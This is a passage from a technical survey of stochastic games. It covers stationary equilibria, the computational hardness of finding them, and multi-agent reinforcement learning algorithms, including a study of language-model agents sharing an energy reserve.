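A player who always keeps in their own state gets 1/(1−0.75) = 4. If player 2 keeps, player 1 should send, because player 1 then gets a total of 12 from state 2, worth 9 one stage earlier. If player 2 sends, player 1 earns nothing by sending and should keep. If player 1 sends, player 2 should also send, which yields about 5.1 rather than 4. If player 1 keeps, player 2 should keep. So player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 2, while player 2 wants to match player 1, and no pair of deterministic stationary strategies can satisfy both.

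In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. This randomization is surprising because the players never move at the same time, so neither has a current move to hide from the other.

Value iteration from a guess of zero never finds this equilibrium and instead settles into a cycle of five rounds. Each round adds a stage at the beginning of the game, so the players go through the five strategies in reverse order. Both plan to keep for two stages. Then player 2 switches to sending, player 1 switches one stage later, and player 2 goes back to keeping one stage after that. In the stationary equilibrium, each player expects 4 when the game is in their own state. In the cycle, player 1 expects between 5.2 and 6.8 in their own state and player 2 expects between 4.3 and 4.7 in theirs, so the cycle is better for whoever is about to act.

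Zinkevich and colleagues also tested random games with simultaneous moves at γ = 0.75. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, value iteration failed to reach a stationary equilibrium under any of eight rules for choosing among equilibria. One of those rules led to a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. However, the cycle is not guaranteed to be short in general. The estimates are bounded, so two of them must eventually be close, but this could take many rounds.

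### Action values can leave out the strategy

The two-state game has another troublesome property. In its stationary equilibrium, the action values Q_i(s,a) are:

| State | Action | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Send | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | Keep | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | Send | 3 | 4 |

Player 2 is indifferent in state 2, so these numbers are consistent with any probability of sending there. In the slides *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games*, Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005) show that this missing probability matters. If player 1's payoff increases by 1 when player 1 sends in state 1 and when player 2 keeps in state 2, all eight equilibrium action values stay the same, but player 2 must send with probability 3/4 instead of 5/12.

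In a one-shot game, the payoff matrix is enough to find a mixed equilibrium. Here, player 2's probability in state 2 must make player 1 indifferent in state 1, and the auxiliary game at state 2 doesn't include that requirement.

An algorithm could supply the missing information by storing state values as well. If player 2 sends with probability q, state 2 is worth 7 − 4q to player 1. This value is 16/3 in the original game, which gives q = 5/12, and 4 in the altered game, which gives q = 3/4. Zinkevich and colleagues mentioned this possibility but knew of no algorithm that used it. Later hardness results imply that storing more values cannot make stationary equilibria easy to find in general.

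### Correlated equilibria

Randomising independently can be wasteful. In the auxiliary game for an expected value of 3.75, it sometimes leads both fleets to take at once. Suppose a mediator instead draws one of three outcomes with equal probability: both restrain, only fleet 1 takes, or only fleet 2 takes. The mediator then tells each fleet only its own action. A fleet told to take knows that its rival will restrain, so it obeys because taking earns 6.5 and restraining earns 6. A fleet told to restrain thinks its rival is equally likely to take or restrain. Both of its actions then earn 3.75, so it has no reason to disobey. On average, each fleet gets 4.67.

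A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions from which a mediator draws recommendations, and no player gains by disobeying after hearing theirs. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player gains by opting out before hearing the recommendation and choosing an action without it. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

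In one-shot games, both concepts are much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. Their conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so a linear program can find a solution. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players' probabilities to be independent, so its conditions contain products of unknowns. This gave reason to hope that correlation would also make stationary equilibria of stochastic games easy to compute.

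### What PPAD-hardness means

An equilibrium always exists, so the question is how hard it is to find one. Computer scientists measure this difficulty using PPAD, a class of problems that Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. Its defining problem concerns a huge directed graph in which every point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Short programs compute where the arrows lead. We are given a point with an arrow out but none in. The path from that point must end somewhere, so there is at least one other end point, and the task is to find one. The obvious method is to follow the path, but it can be very long, since a graph whose points have 100-digit binary names has about 10^30 points.

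A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-complete. Most researchers doubt that such problems have polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody has proved that they don't. PPAD-hardness concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with value iteration's high success rate on small random games.

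Stochastic games are at least as hard as one-shot games, because a game with one state and γ = 0 is a one-shot game. The main result of Deng and colleagues is that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is in PPAD, so by this classification it is no harder than the one-shot problem. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) could not verify one step of that proof and gave their own in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, for discount factors that are not too close to 1.

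### Hard games in which players take turns

Turn-based games avoid the difficulty of one-shot Nash equilibria, since only one player chooses in each state. If the game has a known last stage, working backwards from it solves the game quickly. But Jin and colleagues proved that finding stationary equilibria of infinite turn-based games is PPAD-hard when the number of players can grow. At about the same time, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) that the problem is PPAD-hard even with two players.

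*On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) gives a simpler proof that builds a logic circuit out of states. Each state stands for a variable, and the probability that its player chooses action 1 encodes whether the variable is true. To make state v the opposite of state u, the proof has action 0 at v lead to u and action 1 lead to a fixed payoff. The player at v receives a positive payoff when the player at u chooses 1. At γ = 1/2 and on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, going to u is worth at most 0.10 if the player there almost certainly chooses 0, and at least 0.23 if that player almost certainly chooses 1. If the fixed payoff is worth 0.16, the player at v chooses 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

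Similar constructions give the other gates. These circuits can contain loops, so we cannot evaluate them from inputs to outputs. A stationary equilibrium has to make all the gates consistent at once, and finding such an assignment is PPAD-complete if variables may be undefined as well as true or false. The two-state game is a small loop in which player 1 negates player 2's choice and player 2 copies player 1's, so the equilibrium leaves both variables between true and false.

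The difficulty comes from requiring players to use the same rule every time they return to a state. Looking far ahead isn't the cause, because at γ = 1/2 the effective horizon is only two stages.

These results also show that allowing correlation does not make equilibria easier to find in general. When only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous actions to correlate, so a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is a stationary Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to find in stochastic games, although coarse correlated equilibria are easy to find in one-shot games.

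### Hardness with a single controller

That argument left open whether correlation might help in games where there are actions to correlate. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, studied games in which both players affect the payoffs but only one, the controller, affects the transitions. A single linear program solves these games when they are zero-sum, but in July 2026 they proved that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard in the general-sum case.

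Their construction also encodes a circuit, but two players act in every state that represents a variable. The second player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, so when the controller is almost certain to choose an action, the second player copies it. The controller earns 1 whenever the second player chooses action 1, regardless of its own action, so it chooses actions only for the states they lead to. These incentives force the gates to work even though the players may correlate their actions.

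The result also helps explain why the existence proofs use Kakutani's or Brouwer's theorem. According to Farina and colleagues, a suitable contraction argument for these equilibria would imply that local search, which improves a solution step by step, can solve every problem in PPAD. Complexity theorists consider this unlikely.

The hardness results compare as follows. The accuracy is the amount that a player may still gain by deviating, with normalised payoffs except in the work of Jin and colleagues:

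| Source | What is hard to find | Type of game | γ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Stationary Nash equilibrium | Simultaneous moves, even with one state | 0 is enough | 1/L, with L part of the input |
| Jin and colleagues | Stationary Nash equilibrium | Turn-based, many players | Any fixed value from 1/2 up | A small unspecified constant |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Stationary Nash or coarse correlated equilibrium | Turn-based, two players | 1/2 | A small unspecified constant |
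| Hansen and Nie | Stationary Nash equilibrium | Turn-based, two players who alternate | 1/2 | Anything below about 0.0006 |
| Farina and colleagues | Stationary coarse correlated equilibrium | One controller, two players | Any fixed value from 1/16 up | A small constant |

Hansen and Nie's explicit bound shows how fine the required accuracy can be. Their proof does not rule out a fast algorithm that limits the gain from deviating to 0.01.

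The constants from Daskalakis and colleagues and from Farina and colleagues apply when the equilibrium conditions must hold from every state. If the conditions only need to hold on average over a random starting state, a solution can contain large mistakes in a few states. Both groups can then prove hardness only for an accuracy that becomes finer as the number of states grows. To prove it for a constant accuracy, they need the unproved conjecture that satisfying nearly all the gates of a circuit is as hard as satisfying all of them.

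Exact equilibria become harder to compute with more players. Hansen and Nie show that two-player turn-based games with rational data always have a rational stationary equilibrium, and that finding one is PPAD-complete. With three players, a game's only stationary equilibrium can be irrational. With four, finding a stationary equilibrium exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number, which can require very precise arithmetic.

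### Structures that make equilibria easier to find

Letting strategies depend on the stage number removes much of the difficulty. At γ = 0.8, with normalised payoffs between 0 and 1, everything after the first 21 stages is worth less than 0.01. We can solve the last of these stages, use its payoffs as continuation values for the stage before, and continue back to the first. A linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium at each stage, so the computation takes polynomial time if 1/(1−γ) is not too large. In turn-based games, the same method gives an approximate Nash equilibrium. With simultaneous moves, Nash equilibria remain hard to compute because even a single stage can be a hard one-shot game.

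The drawback is a longer strategy, with 21 rules for each state instead of one. The choice between equilibria also remains. In the fishery game, both fleets take every year if we work backwards from a final value of 0, but restrain every year if the final value is 15.

In single-controller games, a shared random draw at the start also helps. Farina and colleagues explain that efficient learning algorithms can find a coarse correlated equilibrium in which this draw selects a deterministic stationary strategy for each player for the whole game. The initial draw then correlates the players' actions in different states. The problem becomes hard when the mediator must make a fresh draw at every stage, based only on the current state.

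Other tractable cases restrict the payoffs. If all players have the same payoffs, they can act as one decision-maker and solve a Markov decision process. *Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) proved that some variants of a learning algorithm based on correlated equilibria converge in these common-interest games and in zero-sum games. Single-controller games are also easy if the controller doesn't directly affect anyone's payoffs. The other players can find a coarse correlated equilibrium separately in each state, and the controller can then solve a Markov decision process.

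Jin and colleagues identify two more kinds of turn-based game in which approximate stationary equilibria are easy to find. In one, the number of states is fixed. In the other, each player controls one state and earns payoffs only there, and all payoffs in the game have the same sign. If the payoffs are positive, every player wants the game to return to their own state as often as possible. A single function then rises whenever any player improves their own payoff, so the players can take turns improving their strategies until nobody can gain much more. The strategies they reach form a deterministic equilibrium.

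In this last case, if some payoffs are positive and others negative, a deterministic equilibrium may not exist, and Jin and colleagues prove that deciding whether one does is NP-hard. They leave open whether a randomised equilibrium is easy to find then. If players can also earn payoffs in states they don't control, finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard again.

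## How learning agents estimate future effects

The methods so far all start from known payoffs and transition probabilities. A fleet that doesn't know how its catch affects the stock can't write down an auxiliary game, but it can fish, see what happens and adjust its estimate of what each action is worth. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes this kind of learning as a sample-based extension of dynamic programming. Dynamic programming updates all states in each round by averaging over every possible next state, whereas a learning agent corrects one estimate at a time, using the next state it observes.

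### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the standard method for a single agent. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a). Each time it takes action a in state s, earns r and arrives in s', it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1−η) Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max over a' of Q(s',a') ].

The step size η, between 0 and 1, determines how far the old estimate moves towards the number in brackets. That number is a sample of the right-hand side of Bellman's equation, with the observed next state in place of the average over next states. The agent never estimates P(s'|s,a). If an action often ruins the stock, many of its samples contain no future payoff, which lowers the estimate for that action.

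Suppose again that γ = 0.8 and that fleet 2 takes with probability 1/4. In the Good state, fleet 1 estimates the value of restraining at 6 and of taking at 5. It takes while fleet 2 restrains, and earns 5. If the stock survives, the sample is 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 9.8, and a step size of 0.1 raises the estimate for taking to 5.48. If the stock collapses, the sample is 5 and the estimate stays at 5. With enough seasons, and a fresh stock after each collapse, the estimates settle at 7.5 for restraining and 6.25 for taking, so the fleet learns to restrain even though it never learns that taking adds 1/2 to the probability of collapse.

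The estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The sum of the step sizes must be infinite, so that the agent can correct any initial error, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the effect of noise shrinks to zero. A step size η of 1/n at the n-th update of an entry meets both conditions. Agents usually choose a random action some fraction of the time so that they keep trying every action.

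Learning from samples is slower than computing with a known model. Rawat notes that the error shrinks geometrically in dynamic programming but only sublinearly in Q-learning. In Rawat's simulations, where dynamic programming was feasible, it generally matched or beat learning.

### Minimax-Q

In a zero-sum game, what a player can get from the next state also depends on the opponent. Littman's minimax-Q (1994) therefore keeps an estimate for every pair of actions and replaces the maximum with the value of a matrix game:

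Q(s,a,b) ← (1−η) Q(s,a,b) + η [ r + γ val Q(s') ],

where Q(s') is the matrix of current estimates for the next state. This amounts to running value iteration with the Shapley operator from samples, one matrix entry at a time.

Take the matching game from the zero-sum section, with γ = 0.5, where play continues only if both players show heads. Suppose player 1's estimates are:

| | Heads | Tails |
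|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1.2 | 0 |
| **Tails** | 0 | 1 |

This matrix has the value 1.2/2.2 ≈ 0.545. Both players now show heads, player 1 earns 1, and the game continues. The sample is 1 + 0.5 × 0.545 ≈ 1.273, so a step size of 0.5 moves the upper left entry from 1.2 to 1.236. The correct entry is 1.281. Player 1's probability of showing heads falls from 0.455 to 0.447, and with the correct entry it would be 0.438. If the update used the matrix's largest entry instead of its value, the sample would be 1.6, as if the opponent were willing to match on heads again.

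Minimax-Q converges under the same conditions as Q-learning, because the Shapley operator is a contraction. The agent must observe the opponent's actions and solve a linear program at each update. It learns the cautious equilibrium strategy even against an opponent with an obvious weakness.

Littman tested the method on a soccer game in which two players on a small grid try to carry a ball into each other's goal. According to Rawat, minimax-Q won 53.7% of its games against a hand-built opponent, compared with 26.1% for a Q-learning agent. That comparison depends on how one opponent happened to play. In a harder test, each agent stopped training and then faced a challenger trained specifically to beat it. Minimax-Q won 37.5% of those games. Q-learning won none, because its strategy was deterministic and the challenger could predict every move. An optimal player should break even in a symmetric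 game, so the 37.5% suggests that minimax-Q had not finished learning.

### Nash-Q and friend-or-foe Q-learning

Junling Hu and Michael Wellman extended the idea to general-sum games with Nash-Q (2003). Each agent estimates every player's payoffs and treats the estimates for the next state as a one-shot game. It then computes a Nash equilibrium of that game and uses the equilibrium payoffs to update its estimates. As in value iteration, the result depends on the choice of equilibrium, and agents that choose different equilibria learn inconsistent values.

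Hu and Wellman proved convergence under two alternative conditions on the games that arise during learning. Either every such game has a global optimum, a joint action that gives all players their highest payoff, or every such game has a saddle point, an equilibrium where each player would benefit if the others deviated. The agents must also use that equilibrium in their updates. Rawat's version of the proof shows that the equilibrium payoff then changes by no more than the largest change in the payoffs, just like the value of a zero-sum game, so the update is again a contraction.

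The fishery game shows how restrictive this condition is. If a healthy stock next year is worth v to each fleet, the auxiliary game has a global optimum (mutual restraint) when γv is at least 4 and a saddle point (mutual taking) when γv is at most 2. Between 2 and 4 it has neither, and estimates can easily pass through that range.

Rawat reports that in Hu and Wellman's own tests on grid games, Nash-Q converged in every trial when the game had a unique set of equilibrium values, while agents that ran ordinary Q-learning separately converged in 20% of trials. When there were three possible sets, Nash-Q converged in 68–90% of trials. Each Nash-Q agent has to see every player's rewards, and its tables grow exponentially with the number of players. With ten players and two actions per player, an agent needs 10 × 2^10 = 10,240 entries per state.

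Littman's friend-or-foe Q-learning (2001) avoids choosing among equilibria. An agent assumes that friends will help it reach the largest entry in its own Q-table and that foes will hold it to its minimax value. The updates always converge, but someone has to tell the agent who is a friend, and a wrong label can lower its payoff. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, ran the friend version on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both agents defected, because each one's favourite outcome is to defect while the other cooperates, and each assumed the other would help it get that outcome.

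### Why separate learners face a moving target

The simplest approach is to let every agent run ordinary Q-learning and treat the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct when the other agents' strategies are fixed, but not when they are learning too.

In the earlier example, fleet 1 learned that restraining is worth 7.5 and taking is worth 6.25 against a rival that takes a quarter of the time. If the rival meanwhile learns to take every year, restraining is worth 0.4 and taking is worth 1. Fleet 1's table is then out of date, and as fleet 1 adjusts, its rival's table becomes out of date too.

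Agents that learn separately can still end up at or near an equilibrium. In Rawat's simulation of two firms that repeatedly choose quantities from 0 to 9, independent Q-learners settled at 2.95 on average, where the symmetric equilibrium is 3. In a similar pricing game, the learners settled at exactly the equilibrium price of 4. However, these games have no state, and their equilibria don't involve randomisation, so they avoid two of the main difficulties.

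Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled learning process, in which a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs, can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in all games. Researchers have therefore slowed part of the learning, restricted the games or accepted a weaker kind of equilibrium.

Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso (2002) let an agent change its strategy slowly when it does better than its past average strategy would, and quickly when it does worse. They proved that an idealised version converges in all one-shot games with two players and two actions each.

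In *Decentralized Q-learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, Muhammed Sayin and colleagues (2021) have each agent update its estimates for its own actions quickly and its estimate of each state's value slowly. The state values, which represent future payoffs, hardly change while the agents learn about their actions, so the agents are learning an almost fixed auxiliary game. The slow updates then imitate value iteration. In discounted zero-sum games, both agents converge to equilibrium, although neither sees the other's actions or needs to know that it has an opponent. The guarantee applies only in the limit, so it gives no estimate of how long learning takes.

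**Policy gradient.** An agent can adjust the probabilities in its strategy in whichever direction raises its discounted payoff, instead of keeping a table of values. In the fishery game at γ = 0.8, suppose both fleets take with the same probability and follow their exact gradients. Both learn to restrain every year if they start at 0.4, and to take every year if they start at 0.6. As in value iteration, the starting point determines which equilibrium they reach, and the randomised equilibrium at 1/2 is the boundary between the two outcomes.

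Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, cites games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in which policy gradient can fail to converge even when it starts close to an equilibrium.

Policy gradient works reliably in Markov potential games. These games have a single function of all the players' strategies, called a potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own discounted payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Each agent's improvements therefore raise the same function, so the agents can't keep cycling through the same strategies. With exact gradients, they need about 1/ε² steps to reach an equilibrium in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

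The prisoner's dilemma has a potential, but the fishery game does not, because the fleets influence the stock. Starting from permanent restraint at γ = 0.8, let the fleets make these four changes in turn:

| Change | Effect on that fleet's discounted payoff |
|---|---|
| Fleet 1 starts taking every year | −6.67 |
| Fleet 2 starts taking half the time | +0.63 |
| Fleet 1 goes back to restraining | 0 |
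| Fleet 2 goes back to restraining | +5 |

The fleets end where they started, so a potential would have to return to its starting value. But the changes add up to −1.04. The same four changes add up to exactly zero in the stage game at Good.

### Guarantees for separate learners in 2026

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, September 2026) gives a guarantee for every finite discounted general-sum game. The players share no information or random numbers while they learn. Their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, even if players may opt out with strategies that depend on history.

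The algorithm cuts the game off after H stages and plays it over and over. Changes to early actions alter how often the players reach each later situation, which disturbs what they are learning there. The algorithm therefore uses the smallest step sizes for the first stages and larger ones for later stages. After T repetitions, the most that a player could still gain on average is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)), so the number of repetitions needed for an error of ε has H in its exponent:

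| γ | Stages kept for ε = 0.1 | Exponent of 1/ε in the number of repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 51.3 |
| 0.99 | 757 | 757.3 |

For a fixed γ, H grows only like log(1/ε), so the bound on the total number of repetitions is quasipolynomial in 1/ε. But H also grows slightly faster than 1/(1−γ), so the bound rises very steeply as players become more patient. At γ = 0.9 it exceeds 10^66 repetitions. Learning can be much faster than this worst case. In four small test games, the possible gain from deviating fell within 1,000 repetitions when the players saw the exact values of their own actions. A second version of the algorithm uses only each player's own observed states, actions and costs, but it requires that play reach every state reasonably often.

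Yorulmaz and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same at high accuracy, for any fixed γ, if problems in PPAD take exponential time in the worst case. Backward computation can still find coarse correlated equilibria quickly when a mediator can correlate the players' actions afresh at every stage. Separate learners, however, can only produce a list of strategy combinations in which each player randomises independently, and the hardness result applies to finding such a list of reasonable length. A gap remains between the upper and lower bounds, but the lower bound makes an improvement to polynomial time unlikely.

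Stronger guarantees require games with more structure, such as the Markov α-potential games Etesami studied, in which a common function matches each player's change in payoff to within an error α. In the fishery game at γ = 0.8, four errors must add up to 1.04, so α must be at least 0.26. The algorithm is a form of policy gradient, and each agent sees the state and its own costs. If the agents hold their strategies fixed while they collect data, the average gain from deviating falls like T^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much learning. If they update after every step of one continuing run, it falls like T^(−2/15), so the same reduction takes about 30 million times as much.

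Discounting affects the constants in these bounds but not the exponents. In general, the gain doesn't fall to zero, and the remainder depends on α and on how much one player's action can change the probabilities of the next state. The guarantee is therefore weak for the fishery game, where a single fleet's action changes the chance of collapse by 1/2. It suits large congestion problems better, such as many dispatchers sending jobs to shared machines, because each player has little effect on the next state.

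In *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026), each player instead has a private state that only that player's actions affect, such as the charge of a battery, although payoffs can depend on everyone's states and actions. The average gain from any fixed deviation falls with time T like T^(−1/2), which gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium requires a further stability condition and is guaranteed only in the limit. Learning time depends on each player's own state space, so ten players with 20 states each have to explore 200 private states rather than 20^10 (about 10 trillion) joint states. The objective is the long-run average payoff, so there is no factor of 1/(1−γ), but it matters how long each private state process takes to settle down and to visit all its states.

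None of these three results determines which equilibrium the agents reach. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) addresses this by having each agent broadcast one bit after trying out a strategy for a while. An agent that could do noticeably better by deviating signals "discontent". Otherwise it signals "content" with a probability that rises with its own payoff. The agents later adopt the strategies that most often led all of them to signal "content".

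In the fishery game at γ = 0.8, the fleets could set the rule so that both always signal that they are content under permanent restraint, which is worth 15 to each, but both do so only 0.9^28 ≈ 5% of the time under mutual taking, which is worth 1 to each. If only one fleet takes, both could do better by switching, so neither signals that it is content. The fleets therefore select restraint without revealing their payoffs.

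The method works in any finite discounted game that has a unique best equilibrium without randomisation, clearly separated from the alternatives. The total welfare loss relative to that equilibrium grows like log T, plus a term proportional to T from continued random exploration during trials. A higher γ requires longer trials because agents must estimate payoffs further ahead. The number of strategies is a bigger obstacle. Two players with two actions in each of 20 states have 2^40 joint strategies, and the bound requires more trials than the square of that number, or over 10^24.

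### Varying the weight on the future in trained agents

In an early experiment, separate learners with a higher γ were less cooperative, although one might expect the opposite if they estimate future effects correctly. Joel Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of neural-network agents to collect apples that grow back. An agent could also fire a beam that removed its rival from the game for a while, and agents with a higher γ used the beam more.

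Firing gives the attacker no immediate reward but leaves it more apples over the next few steps, so the reward for aggression is delayed. When apples grew back very quickly, a rival barely reduced the agent's reward, and even agents with a high γ stayed peaceful. A higher γ favours whichever action brings the agent more reward later, whether or not that action is cooperative.

In *Caring for the Future Can Turn Tragedy into Comedy for Long-Term Collective Action under Risk of Collapse*, Wolfram Barfuss and colleagues (2020) analysed when patience favours cooperation. In their model, as in the fishery game, selfish actions raise the risk of moving to a degraded state. If collapse is severe enough and the players care enough about the future, the dilemma becomes a coordination problem, and then a game where cooperation is best whatever the others do.

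In the fishery game, patience produces only the first of these changes, because mutual taking remains an equilibrium at every γ. Now suppose each fleet loses m a year when the stock is depleted, instead of earning 0. If both fleets take every year, a healthy stock is worth 1+m more than a depleted one. A fleet that restrains once gives up 1 and gains γ(1+m)/2 on average. If γ(1+m) is above 2, it should therefore restrain even against a rival that always takes. At γ = 0.8, this requires m to be above 1.5.

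Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived such thresholds for agents that actually learn. In their two-state game, cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other agent b_A in the productive state or b_B in the degraded one. The next state is productive only if both have just cooperated. They found two cooperative outcomes to which Q-learners return after a small disturbance:

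- If both agents cooperate in the productive state and defect in the degraded one, a single defection ends cooperation for good. The outcome is stable if γ > c/b_A.
- If both agents cooperate in both states, a defector saves c now but gets b_B instead of b_A at the next stage. The outcome is stable if γ > c/(b_A − b_B).

The first threshold is lower, but in that outcome one exploratory mistake can end cooperation. In simulations that began with defection, the agents consistently learned to cooperate in both states, but this requires a large difference between the states. With the payoffs that Hilbe and colleagues used in their evolutionary simulations (a cost of 1 and benefits of 2 and 1.2), the second threshold is 1.25, which is above any possible discount factor.

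Larger groups make cooperation harder to sustain. In a version with k players, each player's contribution is multiplied by r_A or r_B, depending on the state, and shared equally. A single defector causes degradation with probability 1/k. Cooperation in both states is stable only if k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B). With r_A = 3, r_B = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, this limits the group to four players.

Two cautions apply to experiments of this kind. Garrido-Merchán observes that if agents defect at γ = 0.4 and cooperate at γ = 0.6 in a game whose threshold is 1/2, the result measures the game and provides little information about the algorithm. Geng and colleagues show that sufficiently optimistic Q-learners that rarely explore can end up cooperating most of the time, even in a one-shot game where defection is always better, because their value estimates stay biased.

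A high γ doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained Q-learners with γ = 0.9 on the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the fishery game is based on, and let them see the previous round's actions. Trigger strategies can sustain cooperation there from γ = 1/2 upward, but the agents learned to defect every time. The payoffs help explain this. In repeated games studied by Geng and colleagues, learners reliably found "win-stay, lose-shift", which recovers from mistakes. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector facing that strategy gains 2 now and loses only 2γ in the next round, so the strategy can't sustain cooperation at any γ below 1. Only less forgiving strategies can, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' agents chose actions at random half the time while learning, which makes such a strategy hard to maintain.

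Bharadwaj and colleagues also simulated a lake, based on the GovSim test for language models, where five agents share up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. The agents can each sustainably take 10 tons a month, or 120 tons a year. Independent Q-learners with γ = 0.9 asked for an average of 48 tons each, so they emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tons each. Patience would not help a single agent, because the other four would still empty the lake.

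Their own algorithm, Kant-Q, updates an agent's estimates only when all agents choose the same action. Each agent therefore learns what an action is worth if everyone takes it, and the group's problem becomes a Markov decision process. With a shared random seed for exploration, groups of five and of 200 agents all reached 120 tons each. The outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium, and the algorithm doesn't detect or punish agents that don't follow it.

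When trained on the group's average catch with little exploration, five agents averaged 113 tons but split the catch unequally. With more exploration, they hardly fished and got 2 tons each.

In economic applications, researchers have barely studied the effect of γ on trained agents. Rawat found no paper on macroeconomic models that varies γ over the realistic range, but did find one that reports unstable learning at high values. Researchers have studied changes to the rules of the game more. In a 2025 climate model by Zhang and colleagues, which Rawat describes, regions learn how much to save, trade and cut emissions. A climate club that charges non-members tariffs sustained itself, and it led to different temperatures and output than negotiation between pairs of regions.

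### Language models that share a resource

A language model acting as an agent has no preset discount factor, but its behaviour can reveal how much weight it gives to the future. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of the same model in charge of households that share a renewable energy reserve. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each agent had to keep its own electricity running and couldn't communicate with the others. The reserve refilled fastest at an intermediate level, so drawing it down too far reduced later supply.

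All three models preserved the reserve when total demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all three drew the reserve down too far. At 20%, they requested an average of 1.21 times the maximum refill over the first 12 rounds. The reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, and the same agents then had less electricity.

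For comparison, the researchers computed what selfish optimisers would do. With γ = 0.95, the optimisers would preserve the reserve. If γ were low enough, they would deplete it, much as the language models did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave like impatient optimisers.

This describes the outcome well but doesn't establish that the models are impatient. Even a patient agent may do best to draw from the reserve if it expects the others to drain it, as in the fishery game's equilibrium where all the players take. An agent that misjudges how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern. To separate these explanations, an experiment could tell the agents what the others will do, or give one agent the whole reserve.

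### Counting the effect on what others learn

An ordinary learner treats its rivals' current strategies as fixed, even though its own behaviour affects what they will learn next. Opponent-shaping methods account for this effect when valuing a strategy. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018).

Let p_1 and p_2 be the probabilities with which the fleets take from a healthy stock. An ordinary policy-gradient learner changes p_1 to raise V_1(p_1, p_2). A LOLA learner expects fleet 2 to take a gradient step of its own, of size η, and so considers V_1(p_1, p_2 + η ∂V_2/∂p_2). It moves p_1 in the direction

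∂V_1/∂p_1 + η (∂V_1/∂p_2)(∂²V_2/∂p_1∂p_2).

The second term multiplies how much fleet 2's behaviour affects fleet 1 by how much fleet 1's behaviour changes the direction in which fleet 2 learns.

At γ = 0.8, suppose both fleets start with a 0.6 probability of taking, which leads ordinary learners to take every year. The first term is 0.29, so fleet 1 gains slightly by taking more. But if fleet 1 takes more, the stock is less likely to survive, and fleet 2 has less reason to protect it. This effect on fleet 2's learning is 2.51, and fleet 1's payoff falls by about 7.06 per unit increase in fleet 2's probability of taking. With η = 0.05, the second term is −0.05 × 7.06 × 2.51 ≈ −0.89. The total is −0.59, so fleet 1 takes less. If both fleets learn this way, they reach permanent restraint from any shared starting probability below about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for ordinary learners.

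In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA learners usually learned to cooperate through tit-for-tat, while ordinary gradient learners mostly defected. LOLA requires the other agent's payoffs and learning rule, or estimates of them, and looks only one learning step ahead. When two LOLA agents interact, each also wrongly models the other as an ordinary learner. Alistair Letcher and colleagues (2019) showed that this error can leave both agents worse off, and proposed a version that reduces the shaping term when it would prevent convergence.

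Other methods shape opponents without predicting their gradients. Bharadwaj and colleagues include Foolproof Cooperative Learning (2020) among these methods. It reaches efficient outcomes in symmetric stochastic games by retaliating against agents that deviate.

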